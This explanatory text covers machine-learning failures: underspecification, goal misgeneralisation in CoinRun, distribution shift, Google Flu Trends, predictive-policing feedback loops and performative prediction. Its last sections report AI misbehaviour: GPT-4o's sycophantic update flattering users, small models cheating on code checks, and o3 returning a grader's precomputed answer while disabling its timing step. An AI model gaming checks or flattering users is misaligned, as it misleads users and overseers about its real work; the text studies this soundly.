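Underspecification differs from cases in which the records themselves favour the wrong pattern. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they believe are cancerous. They may have had information that is not in the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would predict the recorded diagnosis less accurately. Every well-trained model would therefore tend to rely on the ink. With underspecification, a model that avoids the fault can score just as highly, but nothing in the training process ensures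 that engineers get that model.

An epidemic shows the problem in miniature. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts reveal only this difference. As an invented example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The two versions fit the early records equally well. Yet the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, its forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting had started.

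They then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. The researchers also made 30 versions of a larger classifier, BiT, varying the seed and the method of setting some starting parameters. They tested all of them on ordinary photographs and then on *stress tests*, which change the images in ways the standard test does not cover. The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

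| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | BiT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost identically on the standard test, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. If those scores followed a bell curve, most would lie between about 15% and 25%. A copy's score on the standard test was also a poor predictor of its score on the altered images. The larger model was much more accurate on every stress test, but its copies still differed far more on those tests than on ordinary photographs.

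The same thing happened in more practical systems. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed closely with human judgements. But when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that released one of these models because of its test score would have left the degree of stereotyping largely to chance. A stress test before release could at least show how much the model stereotyped.

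### The coin at the end of the level

The simple video game CoinRun shows underspecification in an agent that learns by acting. A character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents could handle new levels. In that version, the coin was always at the far right.

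Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score can overstate how well it pursues the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for an agent that just moved right and jumped at random. The trained agent's greater skill at staying alive could easily explain this small difference.

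To find out more precisely what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The agent had therefore learned to move right rather than to go to the wall where the coin used to be. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the agent reached the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

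The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels, from none up to 20%. With 2%, agents were far more likely to go for a moved coin, and larger shares helped further. The other 98% of levels still fitted both rules, but in the 2%, an agent following the wrong rule could miss the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident about 55% of the time, it misses roughly 45% of the coins in those levels, or 0.9% of all coins. Training could reduce this small loss by correcting the wrong rule, which caused no loss when the coin was never moved.

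Unlike D'Amour's image classifiers, these agents behaved consistently across ten random seeds. Several rules fitted the data, but the learning method produced the same wrong one every time. Disagreement between trained copies is good evidence of underspecification, but looking for it would not have revealed the problem here.

### More varied data

The CoinRun result suggests that a few well-chosen examples can teach an agent more than a very large number of ordinary ones. The obstacles in the original levels varied a great deal, so the agents learned to avoid them, but they learned to look for the coin only when its position varied too. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over just the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in it.

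Misleading patterns are not always so easy to correct. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, long after the corner had stopped being a perfect guide.

In Zech's X-ray study, balancing the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate made the network's score at Indiana almost equal to its score at the training hospitals. This was partly because the score at the training hospitals fell, from as much as 0.899 to 0.739. The balancing had mostly removed the benefit of recognising the hospital, but a manager who looked only at that score would think it had made the model worse.

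Balancing the data works if somebody knows what to balance. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined models trained on X-rays in which all the COVID-19 cases came from one source and all the other images from another. These models lost half their predictive performance on images from other sources. The researchers then built a seemingly better collection, with both kinds of image from one region of Spain. Models trained on it also did well on their own test set and poorly elsewhere.

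*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcuts, although more accurately labelled and less biased data can. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* provides some evidence for careful selection. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast gave away the diagnosis in one public COVID-19 collection, but not in three that medical professionals had assembled. That check covered only those two clues, so other shortcuts might remain.

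### Training for the worst-off group

If varied data are scarce, engineers can change how much the existing examples count. In the bird photographs, the examples fall into four groups: water birds and land birds, each on water and on land. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs, so a rare group hardly affects the result. A method called Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

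$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here *g* is a group and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples in it.

To see the difference, imagine 1,000 photographs, of which 950 show a bird on its usual background. A model that looks only at the background is wrong on 5% of them. Another model looks only at the bird and is wrong on 10% of every group. Ordinary training prefers the background model. Group DRO prefers the other, because the background model is wrong about every water bird on land. (These numbers are invented.)

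The method requires a group label for every training example, so somebody must already have identified and recorded the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls this assumption common but unrealistic. The study compared correction methods on small datasets with strong shortcuts, and formed the groups by analysing which parts of each image had influenced the model. The number of groups also grows quickly as attributes are combined. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset with three racial categories and two sexes, which makes six combinations for each diagnosis. It also warns that simply balancing the groups may help more on some datasets than on others.

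Newer methods try to discover the groups automatically. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) reports that one such method narrowly outperformed Group DRO on images of skin lesions, without using group labels in training. On another benchmark, however, it did worse than methods that use group labels to choose between trained models, so group labels can still help.

Most of this research still uses small models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, tests its method on ResNet-50 and BERT, which D'Amour and colleagues also used in 2020. A method that improves these models may not have the same effect on much larger ones.

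### Looking for causes

A third approach is to look for relationships that stay the same in different places. A scanner mark may correlate with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, while the disease should affect the lungs in much the same way at both. D'Amour and colleagues cite several proposals for finding these stable relationships using data from multiple environments, in the hope that they reflect causes. Langosco and colleagues say only that such methods might help with goal misgeneralisation.

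These methods need environments in which the shortcut does not always match the label. In the COVID-19 collections that took positive and negative images from separate sources, an image's source always matched its diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues explain that a common technique, which makes a model ignore where an image came from, cannot work there, because the model would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

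A relationship can also hold everywhere without being useful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model might learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that such a model could do well at other hospitals, which also use chest tubes, and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

The asthma rule could pass the same check if every hospital sent asthma patients to intensive care. Group DRO would not catch it either, because the model's predictions for asthma patients matched the records. Data from a hospital that treated these patients differently might expose the problem, but in the 1990s doctors caught it because they knew the patients had gone to intensive care.

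## When the world changes or the model changes it

The pneumonia networks failed when researchers tried them on X-rays from another hospital. A model used where it was trained can fail in a similar way as conditions change over time. Sometimes the model causes the change, because decisions based on its outputs affect what happens next or what people record.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* stand for a case's inputs and *Y* for its outcome. The joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*), which gives the frequency of every combination, splits in two ways:

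$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use these parts to distinguish three kinds of distribution shift.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome does not:

$$P_{\text{old}}(X) \neq P_{\text{new}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X)$$

A university that used to attract mostly school-leavers might begin to attract older applicants. A perfect model would still be right about each of them, but a real one has had few older applicants to learn from. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals that switched from one international list of diagnosis codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10). A model trained before the switch has learned nothing about the new codes.

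In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes changes:

$$P_{\text{old}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(Y)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a clinic's X-ray patients used to have pneumonia, and that a certain kind of image meant a 50% chance of it. During an epidemic, 40% of patients have the disease. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the odds for that kind of image rise by a factor of

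$$\frac{0.4/0.6}{0.1/0.9} = 6$$

Even odds become six to one, or a chance of 86%. If the clinic knows the new frequency, it can make this correction without retraining the model.

In *concept drift*, the same inputs come to mean something different:

$$P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X)$$

Polished prose in admissions essays may be an example of concept drift, now that language models can write it. Xiong and colleagues mention suicide risk, whose causes changed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Correcting for concept drift usually requires new data on outcomes. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift, so it can be hard to tell which correction a model needs.

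### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already published this figure, but with a delay of about two weeks. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) investigated why Google's estimates had gone wrong.

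Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some would match by accident, and even one unrelated term in a million would make 50. Other terms matched because they were popular in winter. The engineers removed some of these by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the system still completely missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Lazer and colleagues describe the first version, which had learned this seasonal shortcut, as "part flu detector, part winter detector".

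Google updated the model in 2009, but it later developed a different problem, producing estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. The estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013.

Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had caused the model's errors. They doubted the common explanation, that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu, because the errors lasted over two years and the same model had handled earlier scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could increase flu searches by people without flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how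 to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the 45 terms its model used. If this explanation is right, Google caused the concept drift by improving another product, its search engine.

A simple forecast from the CDC's own older figures and the time of year had an average error about 36% smaller than Google's. Combining the two sources made the error about 52% smaller than Google's, so the searches contained useful information. Google's mistakes were also easy to spot, because an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. Google could have corrected most of the problem by regularly comparing its estimates with the CDC's figures.

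### How quickly current models decay

Recent studies have found that models' performance decays at very different rates. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) took models trained on a 2022 health survey and applied them unchanged to all 430,755 people in the 2023 survey. Their AUC fell by no more than 0.0016, though a year is a short time for heart disease and its risk factors to change.

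*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models over four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell by 24–30%. Retrained models scored 6.4–9.5% higher than an unchanged one, but they too got worse in later periods. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) cautions that a score may fall because the new cases are harder to predict rather than because the model is out of date. The fraud results could reflect both causes.

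A mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave stayed on target for up to five months, according to *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026). During that time the share of its warnings that were correct fell sharply, and the drift indicators, which checked for changes and gaps in the model's inputs, did not explain why. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, these checks will not detect it, and the operator has to wait to see which customers leave.

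The models that score best at launch can lose accuracy fastest. Holzinger and Colletti trained models to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. Recurrent networks, which process words in order, fitted the training period best, but their error later rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. A simpler model that ignored word order started with a higher error of about 0.76, but it rose by less than 0.09. The recurrent networks therefore remained slightly better on average in later periods, and the simpler model overtook them only on reviews written long after training. The better choice for a shop depends on how soon it can retrain.

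Popular tests often hide this kind of decay. *TabReD* (2024) identified 53 existing datasets that probably contained changes over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to test models on later data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) notes that methods that make predictions by looking up similar past cases do very well on shuffled data but much worse on later data.

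Retraining on all its data is expensive for a company that constantly collects more. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) used ten years of music and podcast histories from roughly 10,000 Spotify listeners. After a year, a model that was never updated was less accurate than one retrained on all the new data. Adding a random fifth of the new data every six months closed 38% of that gap. Adding a selection chosen to be varied but similar to the latest month's listening closed 72%.

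Hospitals have a harder time because experts must label new cases and regulators may have to approve a changed model. Xiong and colleagues propose training a model to perform well in the worst of several plausible futures, each a mixture of patterns from past years and the present. They report that this made predictions of suicide risk more stable through the coding switch and the pandemic. The method offers less protection against a change unlike anything in the hospital's history.

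### Outcomes that nobody observes

Retraining requires new outcomes, but an organisation may see these only for the people it selected. Such outcomes are selective labels, like the grades of admitted students. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have done so. A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that selective labels make a new system difficult to evaluate because the data come from the decision process the system is supposed to improve.

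If *R* = 1 means that a judge released the defendant, the records show

$$P(Y \mid X, R=1)$$

but a court considering whom to release needs *P*(*Y* | *X*). The two are equal if, among people with the same recorded inputs, release had nothing to do with how they would behave. Statisticians call this assumption *selection on observables*.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, illustrate how it can fail. Imagine that judges can see gang tattoos, which the records do not mention, and never release a young defendant who has one. Suppose that 40 of 100 young defendants have tattoos and 60% of those would miss their court date, compared with 15% of the others. (The numbers are invented.) The records cover only the others, so a model learns that 15% of young defendants miss court. If a court used that figure to release all 100, the real rate would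 be

$$0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 15\% = 33\%$$

### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions about who should wait for trial in jail. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained their model to predict that risk.

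Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court. This suggests that judges misjudged risk, but they might instead have thought jail so harmful that they accepted even very high risks.

To separate these explanations, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so the two groups dealt with similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If those judges had ranked risk as the model did, the extra people would all have been among the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges released.

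The same comparison allowed a test that used only known outcomes. The researchers started with the people whom the lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those the model ranked riskiest. The second-most-lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Following the model's ranking could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing the same 6.6 points more.

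Completely replacing the judges' ranking would also release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. By that estimate, following the model could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear.

These larger estimates assume selection on observables, meaning that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore considered the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. Even then, there would be roughly 14% fewer failures to appear (about 58% of the first gain) or 19% fewer people in jail (about 44% of the second). Much of the benefit came from jailing high-risk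 people whom judges had released, and the records showed how those people behaved.

The figures also assume that judges would follow the model every time, which only a trial could test. Judges may care about more than court attendance. The model's ranking also reduced rearrests by 11.1%, while the share of people in jail from racial or ethnic minorities was similar (90.1%, against 88.9% under the judges). The study is strong evidence that the judges ranked risk poorly, but its headline gains are upper estimates for a court where judges sometimes overrule the model for bad reasons. D'Amour describes newer statistical methods for comparing human and AI-assisted decisions when labels are selective, which Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated on criminal justice data.

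### Two districts with equal crime

Selective labels do more harm when a model's decisions determine which labels it gets next. This is a feedback loop, similar to how replying to unwelcome posts may bring a user more of them.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but by chance A has six recorded crimes and B has four. Each day one patrol goes to the district with more records. It finds a crime on half its visits, and only crimes that a patrol finds go into the records. A's total therefore rises by an average of one every two days, while B's stays at four.

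| Days | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| 100 | 56 | 4 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 506 | 4 | 99% |

No patrol ever visits B, so nothing can correct the original accident. More data make the forecast more confident and less accurate.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less extreme rule, under which a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. District A then gets 60% of the patrols at first, and those patrols find 60% of the new crimes on average. The forecast seems to have been right, although the districts are identical. Early luck can push A's share up or down, and nothing pulls it back towards 50%. In the long run the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the starting records:

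$$\text{long-run share of A} \sim \text{Beta}(6, 4)$$

From this start, there is about a 75% chance that A will permanently get more than half the patrols, and a 17% chance that it will get more than three-quarters.

A small real difference in crime has an even larger effect. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, equal numbers of patrols produce 10 records in A for every 11 in B. B then gets slightly more patrols, which produce still more records. Ensign and colleagues proved that B eventually gets all the patrols, even though it has only 52% of the crime.

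They also simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 379. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. The forecasting program PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used at the time, also failed to settle on the right division of patrols when the researchers ran it on the Oakland data.

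The remedy they propose is to keep fewer records from places that patrols visit more often. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the police should discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and 10% of those in B. With 100 patrols that each have a chance *λ* of finding a crime, the expected numbers left are

$$90\lambda \times 0.1 = 9\lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10\lambda \times 0.9 = 9\lambda$$

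so the records show equal crime. In the simulations, this correction brought the forecasts close to the true rates. But it assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more aggressively in A, the remaining records will still exaggerate its crime.

### When retraining settles on a bad model

In the policing example, the forecast changes only what the police record. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, provides a general theory of models that influence what they predict. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that results from using model *θ*, and let *Z* be one case with its outcome. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases it helps to create:

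$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining does not minimise this quantity. It takes the data produced by the current model, *θ<sub>k</sub>*, and finds the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Retraining is then unnecessary, but the model may still be poor.

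A hypothetical bank predicts a single default rate *θ* for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest if the predicted rate is high. Higher interest makes the loans harder to repay, so the real default rate is 0.05 + 0.5*θ*. The bank first predicts 5%, but 7.5% of the borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, but 8.75% default. With more retraining, the prediction approaches 10%, at which point it matches the real default rate and retraining no longer changes it.

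If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the stable model's average loss is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0 - 0.1)^2 = 0.09$$

If the bank had predicted 0% and charged the lowest interest, only 5% of borrowers would have defaulted and the loss would have been 0.05, the lowest possible. The stable model has nearly twice that loss and causes twice as many defaults, yet it would pass any test on the bank's current records because its prediction matches them exactly. Retraining can't find the better model because it assumes the 10% default rate is fixed, when half of it results from the higher interest borrowers pay.

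*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that the best model's performative risk is never higher than a stable model's. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining converges and the two kinds of model are close together. Roughly, predictions must not affect outcomes too strongly. In the bank's case, each round of retraining halves the prediction's distance from 10% because the effect of *θ* is 0.5. With an effect of 0.1, the stable model's loss would be about 0.052, close to the best possible 0.05. With an effect above 1, retraining would keep raising the prediction until it reached 100%.

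*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes a modified form of retraining that aims for the best model instead of a stable one. The method requires some knowledge of how people respond to predictions, which ordinary records may not supply. A similar theory applies to generative models trained partly on their own output. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, cites a proof that retraining these models converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

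Low performative risk means only that a model predicts well. A lender that drove almost every borrower into default could have low performative risk, because defaults would be very easy to predict.

### Random decisions and random audits

A bank that always follows its model never sees what would have happened at other interest rates, just as the patrols never see district B. One remedy is *exploration*, making some decisions at random to learn from the results. If the police chose a district by tossing a coin, their records would soon show that A and B have equal crime. They could also send nine patrols in ten by forecast and the tenth at random, and weight each record by one divided by the chance that a patrol was there. But if a district has only a 1% chance of a patrol, one crime found there counts as 100, so the estimates vary a great deal.

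Exploration also costs money. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse. If 30% of them default and repay nothing, the bank loses $60,000, minus the interest the others pay. It learns the default rate of refused applicants to within about 6 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 loans and cost four times as much. The borrowers who default are also harmed, because they now have a debt they cannot repay.

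A random audit checks a sample of cases without changing the original decisions. A hospital could give blood tests to randomly chosen patients with low risk scores, to see whether the scores miss illness. A university could ask new readers to assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the model's scores. This takes only staff time, and it might have revealed able applicants whom GRADE and a hurried reviewer both underrated. But it would only add another opinion, because the university can't observe the grades those applicants would have earned.

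How much exploration is acceptable depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. A shop can show a few random products at little cost, but random patrols take officers away from places that need them and expose residents to extra searches. Few courts would release defendants at random to improve a dataset. Kleinberg and colleagues did not need random releases because judges already differed in leniency, which created something close to an unplanned experiment. But these differences provided no outcomes for the 17.1% of defendants whom the most lenient judges jailed.

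## Whether broadly trained language models avoid these failures

Most of the models described so far learned from one kind of record. The shop's program had page views and purchases, and the pneumonia model had hospital files, but neither had any information about what a television is for or what asthma does to the lungs. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with far more. In *pretraining*, its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection that covers much of what people have written. Its loss on a text of *T* pieces is

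$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the piece *x<sub>t</sub>* that actually came next. The target is as narrow as a click, but the records are much broader. To continue a sentence that begins "We already have a television, so for the living room we bought", a model needs some information about households.

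This suggests that a language model should avoid many foolish results. It has learned that few homes need two new televisions in one week, and its training data probably included many medical texts that describe asthma as a danger in pneumonia. People can also tell it their goal in words, which they couldn't do with the shop's program or the agent that ran past the coin.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, supports part of this argument. It compares language models with an older agent that played the video game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented, so it could not recognise that it was scoring points in an unintended way. Modern language models can describe which behaviour their designers would dislike and explain why.

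### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

The argument assumes that a model learns how things work by learning to predict them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on planets, where the right answer is known. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton explained the shape with a law that also solves other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its sun as

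$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999. (*R*² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.) They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points badly.

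To see what rule the model was following, Vafa and colleagues trained it on forces in thousands of other systems and used software to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

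Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to details of the set-up. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100, its internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly.

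A transformer can therefore learn something close to Newton's law. But the version that used 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer who chose between the two versions by prediction error would pick the one that had learned less about forces. The researchers also limited the other version to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires only two.

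None of these models had been trained on physics books. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models that had been (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor, even though anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could have calculated the missing ones. The masses within a system don't change, so multiplying a known force by the squared distance at that time, then dividing by the squared distance at another time, gives the force at that other time.

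The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The models had presumably seen Newton's law many times in training, so it is more likely that they did not connect it with an unlabelled column of numbers. The test is weak evidence of how they would have done with a proper label, and all three models are now old. But it does show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it.

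### How later training narrows the target

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well, so companies train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's method. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

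As a simplification, suppose that the total reward for a response *y* is a weighted sum of the signals:

$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)$$

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. A second signal, based on users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the second has 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and the second has 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The model's knowledge of business is the same in both cases, and the main signal still rates the candid answer above the flattering one.

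For code and mathematics, a program can supply the reward by running tests or checking the answer. This takes little effort and looks objective, but a model can sometimes pass the check without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small models through such training. Some began cheating when their true performance stopped improving, and others when it started to fall. Perhaps cheating becomes the easiest way to raise the score once progress on the task itself slows.

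### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who judge the responses instead of improving them.

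OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it added that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the same mechanism as in the business-plan example, though OpenAI published no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

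The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update, giving the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions.

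OpenAI's A/B test results were weak evidence against sycophancy because they included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree will do well both in training and in the tests.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

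Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy. But the reward used in training measured something else, and it shaped the model's behaviour more than the written goal did. The episode was a specification failure, because a model that maximised the reward would presumably have flattered people at least as much.

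Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is probably a better proxy than an immediate rating, though people who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

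### Cheating on coding and research tasks

Using a program to score a model, instead of relying on users' opinions, does not always prevent these failures. In one of METR's tests, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled a step the scoring program needed to measure the running time, so it appeared to take almost no time.

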